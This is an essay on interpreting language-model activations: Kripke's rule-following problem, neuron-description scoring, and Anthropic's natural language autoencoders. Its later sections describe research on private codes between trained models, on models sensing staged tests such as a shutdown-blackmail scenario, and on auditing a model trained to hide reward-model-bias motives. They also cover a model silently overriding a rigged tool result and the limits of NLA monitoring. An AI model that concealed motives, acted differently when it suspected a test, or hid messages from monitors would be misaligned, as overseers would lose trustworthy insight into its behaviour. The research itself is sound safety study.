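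Another objection is that dispositions cannot account for mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, so he has made no mistake. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only the answers that a speaker is stably disposed to give when clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this helps, because a clear-headed speaker who meant some quus-like function might still give the sum, and would then be wrong. It is hard to exclude that case without stipulating that the speaker means addition. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* is more optimistic, arguing that critics have exaggerated the number of exceptions and that a less demanding requirement than adding any two numbers can deal with the psychological ones.

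Finally, Kripke objects that a disposition determines what Jones *will* answer, while the meaning of "plus" determines what he *should* answer.

All three objections look different for a simulator. Suppose researchers fix its weights, its prompt and the way they turn its output into a number. Call the result S. For any description d and text x, S then returns one prediction:

f(x) = S(d, x)

A description d defines a function only when combined with a simulator S, because another simulator S′ may return different values for the same d. The score therefore applies to the pair (d, S) and can change when researchers replace the simulator. This is why "names of days" could score 1 with a simulator that leaves out holidays and 0.33 with one that includes them.

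The simulator's finite capacity is not much of a problem here. GPT-2 XL can process only texts of limited length, so a simulator that can process the description together with the longest of these texts can make a prediction for every one of them.

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, made functions in exactly this way. They wanted a benchmark with known answers for testing explainers, and some of its functions imitate a neuron that responds to a single topic. Each of these consists of a phrase, such as "plants and botany", and a language model called Vicuna-13B, which receives a word and has to answer 1 if the word is associated with the phrase and 0 if it is not. The function's value is

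s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. If it gives 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", the value is 0.75.

To test whether Vicuna's interpretation of the phrases matched people's, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten words that people associated with each of 140 phrases. Vicuna gave these words an average value of 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words that belonged to other phrases, so its values matched human associations on the whole. Ordinary scoring lacks this kind of check against human practice. But Vicuna's output defines the function's value even where it differs from human judgment. If Vicuna gave "mushroom" 0.3 for "plants and botany", then 0.3 would be correct for that function even if a botanist disagreed.

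Schwettmann and colleagues also trained a version of Vicuna to judge which example fits a description, and it matched the true descriptions to typical examples more accurately than GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the original Vicuna did. Scores from different judge models are therefore not directly comparable.

Kripke's objections about error and normativity still apply to the claim that a simulator fixes what a description *means*. If it did, no simulator could apply a description incorrectly. The score does not depend on that claim, because it measures only how well the description and simulator together predict activity. But a person who reads "names of days" without the simulator may apply it to different words. A high score supports that person's expectations only to the extent that they apply the description as the simulator does, so anyone who publishes a score should also name the simulator and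 give its prompt.

### Natural meanings and short descriptions

David Lewis suggested in 1983 that some candidate meanings are better than others regardless of how people use the word. All instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of "quadding" are not, because quadding is one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", as Lewis puts it, and so less eligible as a meaning. On one reading of Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that fits the speakers' use and assigns the most natural meanings, so "green" means green rather than "green until some date and blue afterwards".

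Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could apply both to properties like green and to mathematical functions. Critics also point out that speakers know what they mean without working out which candidate meaning is most natural. It would be strange if their authority about their own words depended on facts about the structure of the world that they have never considered.

Naturalness can help a reader decide what a description of a neuron claims. A reader who takes "days" to mean days, rather than "days until 2031 and months after that", has chosen the more natural meaning, and the explainer wrote the description in a language whose speakers choose the same one.

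Naturalness is a weaker guide to whether a description is true than to what it means. Lewis's proposal concerns the meaning of words, and it doesn't imply that neurons respond to natural categories. If a neuron is active on both academic citations and Korean text, for example, even the shortest true description of its activity has to mention both. Researchers often favour short descriptions, and it is still sensible to test a simple hypothesis first.

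The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary. If English had a single word for "day until 2031 or month after that", the deviant description would be as short as the usual one. Lewis can answer that days would still be the more natural category. But that answer relies on the naturalness of the category rather than the length of the phrase, and a category that is simple for the network to compute might take a paragraph of English to describe.

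### Function, and the neuron's activity on "May"

In the invented data, the day-names neuron was weakly active on "May", which is not the name of a day. Either the description "names of days" is incomplete, or it is correct and the activation on "May" is an error.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If a thought represents whatever causes it, this thought represents "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person has not made a mistake. Similarly, if a neuron represents whatever activates it, this one represents "day of the week or May", and none of its activations can be a mistake. Smith's failure to carry raises the same problem for dispositions.

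Fodor's solution was that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, while horses would cause them even if cows did not. Applying this to the neuron would require showing that its activity on "May" depends on its activity on weekdays, but not the other way round. This might be true if the network's vector for "May" happened to overlap with its vectors for days.

Ruth Millikan appealed to biological function in a 1990 paper on Kripke's problem. Male hoverflies turn in flight to intercept passing females. No fly can state the rule for how sharply to turn, but flies today have the nervous systems they do because earlier flies whose turns conformed to the rule tended to catch females and leave offspring. The mechanism's function is therefore to produce turns that conform to the rule. A fly with a damaged nervous system may be disposed to turn the wrong way every time, but those turns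 are still errors. The standard comes from what explains the success of earlier flies, so it allows for error in a way that dispositions do not. Millikan holds that it also excludes quus-like rules, because conforming to them does not explain the success.

Training could give a neuron a function, much as natural selection gives one to an organ. If the neuron's activity on "May" helped the model predict dates during training, responding to "May" is part of the neuron's function, and "detects names of days" is incomplete. If the activity is a side effect too slight for training to have removed, "detects names of days" could be a true description of the neuron's function, and its activity on "May" is an error. The activations are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the activity on "May" affected the model's predictions.

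Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. If nearly all the small dark moving things around a frog were flies, snapping at any such thing would have served it as well as snapping at flies. Training has the same limitation. Names of days are nearly always capitalised in edited English, so "capitalised names of days" would often explain the neuron's success as well as "names of days" does. Some neurons may also have no function. No component of an untrained network exists because of what it contributed, though such components can be described accurately.

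The scores described earlier don't measure function, but explainers are often asked about it. A common version of OpenAI's prompt, which Boggust and colleagues used for comparison, has the explainer complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". "Names of days" could be a good answer, even though a simulator that applied it literally would miss "May".

### A language that a machine executes

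In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor answered the regress with a comparison to computers. A compiler translates a program into machine code, which needs no further compiler because the machine is built so that this code directly causes it to operate. Fodor thought that people likewise translate English into an inner language that they use without having to learn or interpret it. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) discusses a related argument by Margaret Boden, that a program's effects in a machine give the program a "toehold in semantics", though this semantics is causal rather than referential.

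Kripke also objected to the appeal to machines. A real machine is finite and can break down. Whether an unexpected output is a malfunction or part of the function it computes depends on what its designer intended, which brings back the question of what someone meant.

For descriptions, this objection matters less than the practical gain. If an explainer writes a program, researchers can run it and compare its output with the component's, without a simulator that has to read English. Schwettmann and colleagues did this for 1,000 numeric functions and 1,000 functions on strings of text. The explainer could try any inputs it liked before it wrote its program. They counted a program g for a numeric function f as a success if

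E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. For a string function, they ran the program on ten test strings and looked for exact matches.

GPT-4 succeeded on 33 per cent of the numeric functions and 23 per cent of the string functions. Its English descriptions of the string functions scored 82 per cent, but on a much easier test, in which a judge picked the right example out of three. One of the functions reverses a word and replaces every "a" with "b", so that "apple" becomes "elppb". A judge could easily match the description "reverses the word and changes a letter" to that example, but writing the program requires specifying which letter changes and what replaces it. Some of the gap between the two scores therefore arises because an English description can be vague in ways that a program cannot.

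Writing a description as code makes its meaning precise, but the description can still be inaccurate. Some of the benchmark's numeric functions have a small interval where other values replace the normal ones. Suppose f(x) is the absolute value of x, except between 0 and 10, where it is about 64. The program "return the absolute value of x" is wrong in nearly all of that interval, but its error by the formula above is only about 0.024, so it passes.

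A larger problem is that many features have no short program. No list of strings covers "legal clauses", for example. Boggust and colleagues therefore designed semantic regexes, a language between English and code. Ordinary regular expressions are patterns that a computer matches against text character by character. Semantic regexes keep the rules for combining patterns, such as "this followed by that" and "either this or that", but their basic elements can also refer to meaning.

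| Element | What it matches | Example | What a reader may still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" | Whether "Color" counts |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" | Whether "colorful" is a form of the same word |
| Field | Any word or phrase in a category | "red" and "blue" for the category "color" | Whether "guitarist" belongs to the category "musician" |
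| Context | Another pattern, but only in a certain kind of passage | "Green Party" in politics, but not "green apple" | Whether a passage is about politics |

Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to describe features of GPT-2 and Gemma-2 in semantic regexes and in English, and to score the descriptions. They found the two about equally accurate. Their statistical test supported this for all three sets of features when measuring whether text that fits the description activates the feature, but only for some sets when measuring whether the description matches known activating examples. The semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two standard methods that use English. When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's activity, it produced an identical semantic regex 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0 and 12.2 per cent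 for the two English methods. Identical wording makes duplicate features easier to find, although two readers could still apply the same wording differently.

People also seemed to understand the language easily. Participants had more questions about how to interpret the English descriptions, although Huang and colleagues had expected a formal language to require training. In the study with 24 participants, semantic regexes led to results as good as or better than English for 9 of the 12 features. One of the three exceptions was a feature that is active on days of the week within full sentences. Its semantic regex was the field "days of the week", and many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description mentioned "specific events", which prompted longer phrases and higher activations.

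Fodor's reply to the regress depends on a machine that executes the language, but no machine executes a field in a semantic regex. A field such as "musician" is an English word inside a formal expression, and a person or a language model has to decide what it covers. Boggust and colleagues report that they used "musician" to describe a feature that is active on the names of famous musicians, and that this description wrongly implies strong activity on "guitarist". They also found that models sometimes misinterpreted the elements of the language. Semantic regexes reduce the number of places where readers can differ, but a description's score still depends on who or what reads it.

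### Whether the regress threatens explanation

Boghossian also objects that if following a rule is only a matter of dispositions, it looks no different from some thoughts causing others. Broome (2012) replies that whether it differs depends on how the disposition works, and that many dispositions work through mental activity. The objection matters for people because we want to distinguish someone who reasons from a premise from someone in whom the premise merely causes another thought.

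The regress of interpretations cannot begin inside a neuron, because a neuron has no rule to interpret. Its weights and the vector it receives cause it to be active on "Tuesday", and its activity may in turn affect the next word. These causes and effects would be the same if nobody had ever described the neuron.

The regress could apply only to the sentence that a researcher or an explainer writes about the neuron, but it would apply equally to "mercury expands when heated" and to every statement of the regress argument. If it left all these sentences without a definite meaning, nobody could explain anything in words, and descriptions of neurons would be no worse off than physics. If one of the replies succeeds for physics, there is no special reason to reject it for descriptions of neurons, provided that somebody who knows the language reads them and checks them against the network. A description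 can still fail to explain because it is false or leaves out what the neuron does, even if every reader agrees on what each word means.

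## How an activation is turned into text and back

In the methods covered so far, one model writes a description and another then reads it to score it. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, includes the reader in training. Its *verbalizer* turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English, and its *reconstructor* tries to recover the vector from those paragraphs alone. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

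A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation as a short list of active directions, which someone then has to name, whereas an NLA encodes it as English text.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the *target*, the model whose activations researchers want to describe. Researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector, using a prompt that contains a placeholder token. They replace that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a fixed number, so the activation enters the network where a word normally would. The verbalizer writes its description one token at a time, without access to the target's input.

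The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the paragraphs inside a fixed prompt. A final learned step then multiplies its vector at the last token by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Šekrst and Geld explain that this step helps because the vector a model has after reading a description lies in a different region of the space from the vector it had while reading the original text.

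Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA describes a vector's direction and ignores its length. Write h for an activation, z for the text that the verbalizer writes about it, and R(z) for the vector that the reconstructor produces from the text. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

To report how well this works, they use the fraction of variance explained:

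FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0.

Both formulas compare vectors only with other vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of the sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that "nothing in this objective constrains" the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. An entirely false text would get a perfect score if the reconstructor could recover the vector from it.

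### A start from written summaries

Training was unstable when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the target. The verbalizer had never received a vector from a middle layer in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a *warm start*, a first phase of training on examples that another model had written.

The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each passage and listed the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, broke off mid-word at "Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed, that the style was that of a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should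 follow. The verbalizer learned to produce such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This training alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude wrote its summary without access to the activation. As instructed, it guessed from the passage what some other model might be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries' layout, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through all later training. So when an NLA's text reads like a report on a model's expectations, it does so partly because its first examples had that form.

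### Training the two models together

After the warm start, training continues without supplied summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes texts for a batch of activations, the reconstructor turns the texts into vectors, and both models are updated based on the error.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The reconstructor outputs a list of numbers, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

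The verbalizer outputs words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts as numbers can, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and those with higher rewards become more likely. The reward for a text is −‖h − R(z)‖², the negative of the reconstruction error. For the open models, the verbalizer writes a group of texts for each activation. If four texts lead to errors of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. Within each training step, the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

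A further term keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start. At each point in a text, the verbalizer gives every possible next token a probability p, and its warm-start version gives the same token a probability q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

Training subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. If the verbalizer raises the probability of one word from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers all the others in proportion, the divergence is about 0.22. If it instead raises the probability of a meaningless string from 0.0001 to 0.5, the divergence is about 3.9, so the string would have to improve the reconstruction much more to offset the penalty. The penalty favours fluent English because the warm-start verbalizer wrote fluent English, but it is no larger for false sentences in that style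 than for true ones.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took several times as many steps as the one before. The NLAs they evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### Differences from a description of a feature

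| | Description of a single feature | Text from an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One direction, across all inputs | A whole activation vector, at one token of one input |
| What the writer receives | Examples of text with the feature's activity marked, or its effects on the output | The vector alone |
| Role of the reading model | Usually scores a finished description | Supplies the reward that shapes the text |
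| What the reading model predicts | When the feature will be active | The original vector |

The verbalizer receives no list of examples to restate, but it can still restate the input. An activation carries a good deal of information about the words that led to it, and a text that repeated those words would make reconstruction easy because the reconstructor is a version of the same network. Chalnev describes the task as writing something that puts the model into a similar state, and such a text need not describe that state. In the Anthropic experiments, the texts sometimes quoted the input word for word. Many of the activations came from inputs too long to quote in full, since a text has fewer than 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, with so little room, encoding what the model is doing with the input may be more efficient than quoting it, but they accept that more training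 could lead to more copying.

A score depends on the model that reads the description, even more so here than with simulators. An FVE is specific to one verbalizer and one reconstructor, which have adapted to each other. Johnny Lin and David Chanin of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts some of the open NLAs in collaboration with Anthropic, gave a reconstructor ordinary feature labels, and the vectors it produced were almost always very far from the features' own directions. Lin and Chanin think the comparison probably has a conceptual flaw, such as a missing step to bring the two kinds of vector into the same region, so this is weak evidence about the labels. But it illustrates that a reconstructor is trained to decode one kind of text, and that a good English phrase may not work as input.

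### Private codes

Two models that train together might develop a code that people cannot read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this *steganography*, the usual name for hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The possibility is real, because in some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into garbled strings while FVE kept rising.

The researchers also tested for a subtler code, in which the verbalizer hides information in its choice of synonyms or the order of its paragraphs. They altered finished texts in ways that keep the meaning and gave the altered versions to the reconstructor. If there were such a code, these changes should have destroyed it and FVE should have dropped sharply. Paraphrasing, shuffling and translation into French all caused only small drops, and the drops did not grow during training. The NLAs in these tests evidently don't rely much on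 exact wording.

Two other changes did lower FVE substantially: compressing the text into two or three sentences, and rewriting it to remove contradictions. The loss may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that both changes remove information, so a loss is to be expected. That is a good answer for the summaries. The other result is a bigger problem, because contradictory claims cannot all be true, yet the reconstructor was using them.

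The tests would also miss a code that lies in what a text mentions rather than how it is worded. One NLA text quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the input. The verbalizer probably made it up. But if a verbalizer mentioned a white jacket at every line break, a reconstructor could learn to treat the jacket as a sign of a line break. This code would survive paraphrase, shuffling and translation into French, and people who understood every word would still miss what the jacket meant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that hidden codes would eventually appear if they trained hard enough, though they have not observed any.

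### Editing the text to change the model's behaviour

Most of the results from here on come from Anthropic, which designed the method, applied it mainly to its own models, and often used other Claude models as judges. Anthropic has also released code and trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can check some of the claims.

The clearest evidence that the texts have something to do with the target's behaviour comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout this text. They passed both versions through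 the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

The subtraction removes whatever the two reconstructions have in common, including any errors they share. They then added the difference to the target's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

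This is a prediction about an intervention, the third step on the scale introduced earlier. It came true often enough to rule out that the text was unrelated to the rhyme. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had been planning anything.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd one. The NLA's texts referred to the reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them to refer to a penalty instead. They averaged the resulting vectors over five texts and added the average at a single token, the bracket that closes the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more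 often than when they added a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it is harder to explain the result as the edit making a particular word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the text captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation, that the vector acts much like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The effect is also fragile, because whether Opus 4.6 chose even numbers in the first place depended on the size of the reward and other small details of the set-up. The behaviour seems not to occur when people use the model through Anthropic's public interface.

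### True themes and false details

In the couplet example, the NLA's text quoted several lines of verse that did not exist. To study false claims of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out every claim it could check against the passage. They describe Haiku as a generally reliable judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

Claims about themes were true most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about specific details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also cited a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were, like that citation, related to the passage. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighbouring tokens.

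The reconstructor can help a little to separate true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a text increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim increased it more than deleting an irrelevant one. On a single text, the differences were too noisy to show which claims to trust.

Training for reconstruction did not weed out false claims, as it should have if true claims help reconstruction more. The share of false claims was substantial at the start and stayed roughly flat, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims directly is more effective, but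 Bazzani and Mossing found that doing this throughout training made the texts vague, so they added the reward only in a short final phase.

The texts became more informative over the same training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in five settings where they knew what the activation should contain, and results improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy with the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A model given the original input would probably do well in all five settings, so the tests show that the texts contain information about the activations, but not that an NLA is the best way to get it.

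All these figures are for false claims about the input, which a judge can check against the passage. Claims about the model's own processing, which a judge can't check this way, might be more or less reliable.

### Signs that a model takes a situation for a test

Researchers want such claims most. Anthropic tests its models in staged situations before release, and a model that treats a situation as a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one staged situation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but an NLA text contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

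Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for texts of this kind in 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 texts. The rate was above 5 per cent on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model had never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic reports rates of 16 per cent for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), compared with less than 1 per cent for real conversations.

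The measure is sensitive to stray claims because it flags a transcript if any one of 50 texts mentions a test. A verbalizer that wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, of transcripts. The comparison with real use is therefore more informative than the percentages. Two out of 50 internal coding sessions (4 per cent) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

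Two further checks gave the expected results. First, they added to the activations a vector that pushes the model towards treating its situation as a test. This raised the rate on all six evaluations where they tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Second, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a laboratory. The rewriting lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

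The results show that the texts respond to something that differs between tests and real use, but not whether it is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld observe that an activation that registered only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the rates as probabilities. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, because the 50 random tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion.

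### Finding a hidden motive

The most practical test was an auditing task, in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the Haiku model on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of the models that score an AI system's answers during training, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the Haiku model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

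With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found NLA texts that referred to known biases of reward models. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to a common cause. It did not help the agent find significantly more of them.

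An NLA for a later layer produced no references to reward-model bias, so success depended on choosing the right layer. It also depended on the grading rules, which the researchers had changed after an earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, though two of the researchers checked the grader against their own judgments of 22 reports.

The verbalizer in this task was a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held knowledge of the documents about the Oxford study, although the NLA's training data did not include them. It could therefore have recognised the chocolate recipe from the activation and supplied the connection to reward models from its own knowledge. An auditor looking for the motive may not care whether that connection came from the activation or from the verbalizer, but the difference is essential to judging whether the text describes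 the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a verbalizer could draw inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which words.

### How the developer advises people to use the texts

Anthropic recommends reading the texts for themes rather than relying on single claims, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming any finding by an independent method before trusting it. An NLA generates up to 500 tokens of text per activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and users have to choose which tokens to examine.

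Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

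In the other case, the model used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph, which does not depend on the NLA, confirmed that the earlier answer had influenced the model's reply more strongly than the tool's result.

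## What successful reconstruction shows about the text

If a reconstructor can recover an activation from a text, the text must contain enough information to tell that activation apart from others. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only this. A text can identify an activation even if its description of what the activation does in the model is false.

### Identifying and characterising

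In one example, a text describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part *identifies* the state, because apologetic vocabulary locates it in activation space, while the second *characterises* it by giving it a role in producing the output.

Suppose the reconstructor gets everything it needs from the identifying clause. These three texts then receive the same score:

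- It fires on words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news.
- It fires on words like "sorry".
- It fires on words like "sorry", and it is the model estimating the reader's social class.

Researchers could tell the texts apart by suppressing the state. If the model then began to deliver bad news bluntly, only the text about softening bad news would have predicted that. An extra clause usually shifts the reconstructed vector a little, but the score depends on whether the shift brings the vector closer to the activation, not on whether the clause is true.

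Šekrst and Geld borrow Kripke's 1980 point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning. The length of a stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but it did not give the phrase's meaning. They also compare the verbalizer to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect, but who doesn't know what the suspect did that night.

A text can identify an activation even if the text is false. The philosopher Keith Donnellan's example fits this better than the metre stick, which really was a metre long. In his example, a guest at a party can pick someone out as "the man drinking a martini" even though the man's glass contains only water.

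The same words can both identify a state and characterise it, so the distinction is less tidy than the example suggests. "Fires on words like 'sorry'" also describes what the state does, and that description could be false. The words "bad news" in a characterising clause can also help to identify a state, since they may well move the reconstruction in the right direction. Identifying and characterising are therefore better seen as two uses of a claim than as two kinds of clause. The argument needs only the premise that identifying a state counts towards the score.

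A defender of the score could accept that premise and still reply that true claims might usually bring the reconstruction closer than false ones, which would make the score indirect evidence of truth even though nobody designed it to be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion experiments give this reply some support, because deleting true claims did the most damage. Šekrst and Geld answer that deleting false but relevant claims did more damage than deleting irrelevant ones. They say a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike, whereas this difference is what we should expect if only closeness matters.

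This answer is a little hasty, because a graded measure of truth could produce the same ordering. A text that cites the wrong chronicle of Korean history still correctly implies that the subject is Korean history. Their stronger answer is that the experiments deleted only claims about the input, so they tested no claim about the role of a state.

### The edits that changed behaviour

The obvious evidence against Šekrst and Geld is that editing an NLA's text can change what a model does. Researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", or a reward for even numbers with a penalty, and added the resulting vector to the model's activation. The output often changed in the expected way, which could not have happened if the edited words contributed nothing to the reconstruction.

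Šekrst and Geld accept the results but deny that they validate the reconstruction score. The edited word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, which shows that the word refers to some state, but not whether that state plays the role the word suggests. The researchers found that out by steering the model and observing its output. A word that led to the same region but described it wrongly would have received the same score.

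That is a good defence of a claim about the score, but anyone who makes it also concedes that researchers can test the texts and that some texts have passed. Šekrst and Geld propose using the editing method for routine checks. A researcher edits a characterising clause and compares the reconstructions from the original and edited texts. If they are the same, the score doesn't support the clause, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and observes whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

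The proposal is easy to carry out because the reconstructor already exists. But as with the original edits, the added vector may act as a new instruction, regardless of what the original activation was doing. Removing the clause's contribution without replacing it would be a stricter test.

### True accounts and false rivals

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the score favours true claims in practice for one released NLA, whose target is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The paper starts from the observation that training never compares two accounts of the same activation, whereas an overseer who reads the text needs to know which of several possible accounts is true.

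No human could make the thousands of comparisons required, so the reconstructor served as the judge. It turned each account c into a vector R(c), and the account's score was the cosine of the angle between that vector and the real activation h:

s(c) = cos(R(c), h)

This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the true activation, which a human reader never sees.

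For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the verbalizer's own text with texts written for eight other conversations. The right text won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote each original text to make a single claim false, leaving 96 to 98 per cent of it unchanged. A judge model found that the meaning had changed in only 48 per cent of cases, and Denamganaï discarded the rest. Against these fluent rewrites, the original won 60.2 per cent of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. This is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it is compatible with no ability to tell true from false. Rewrites with two or four false claims were not clearly easier to reject.

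Lightly paraphrasing the text worsened the reconstruction more than making one of its claims false. On average, a rival version with one false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by 0.06 degrees. In one conversation, for example, the text described the user's field as trademark compliance, and the rival version changed "trademark" to "copyright". A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the angle by 1.78 degrees.

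The reconstruction already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to the direction of the miss, so its distance from the activation barely changes. If we treat the angles as lengths on a flat surface, the new distance is √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06.

The false claim did not interfere with identification either. When Denamganaï used a text to find its activation among 40 candidates, he found the right one 95.0 per cent of the time with the originals and 94.9 per cent with the rivals. Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this result, at least for claims about the conversation.

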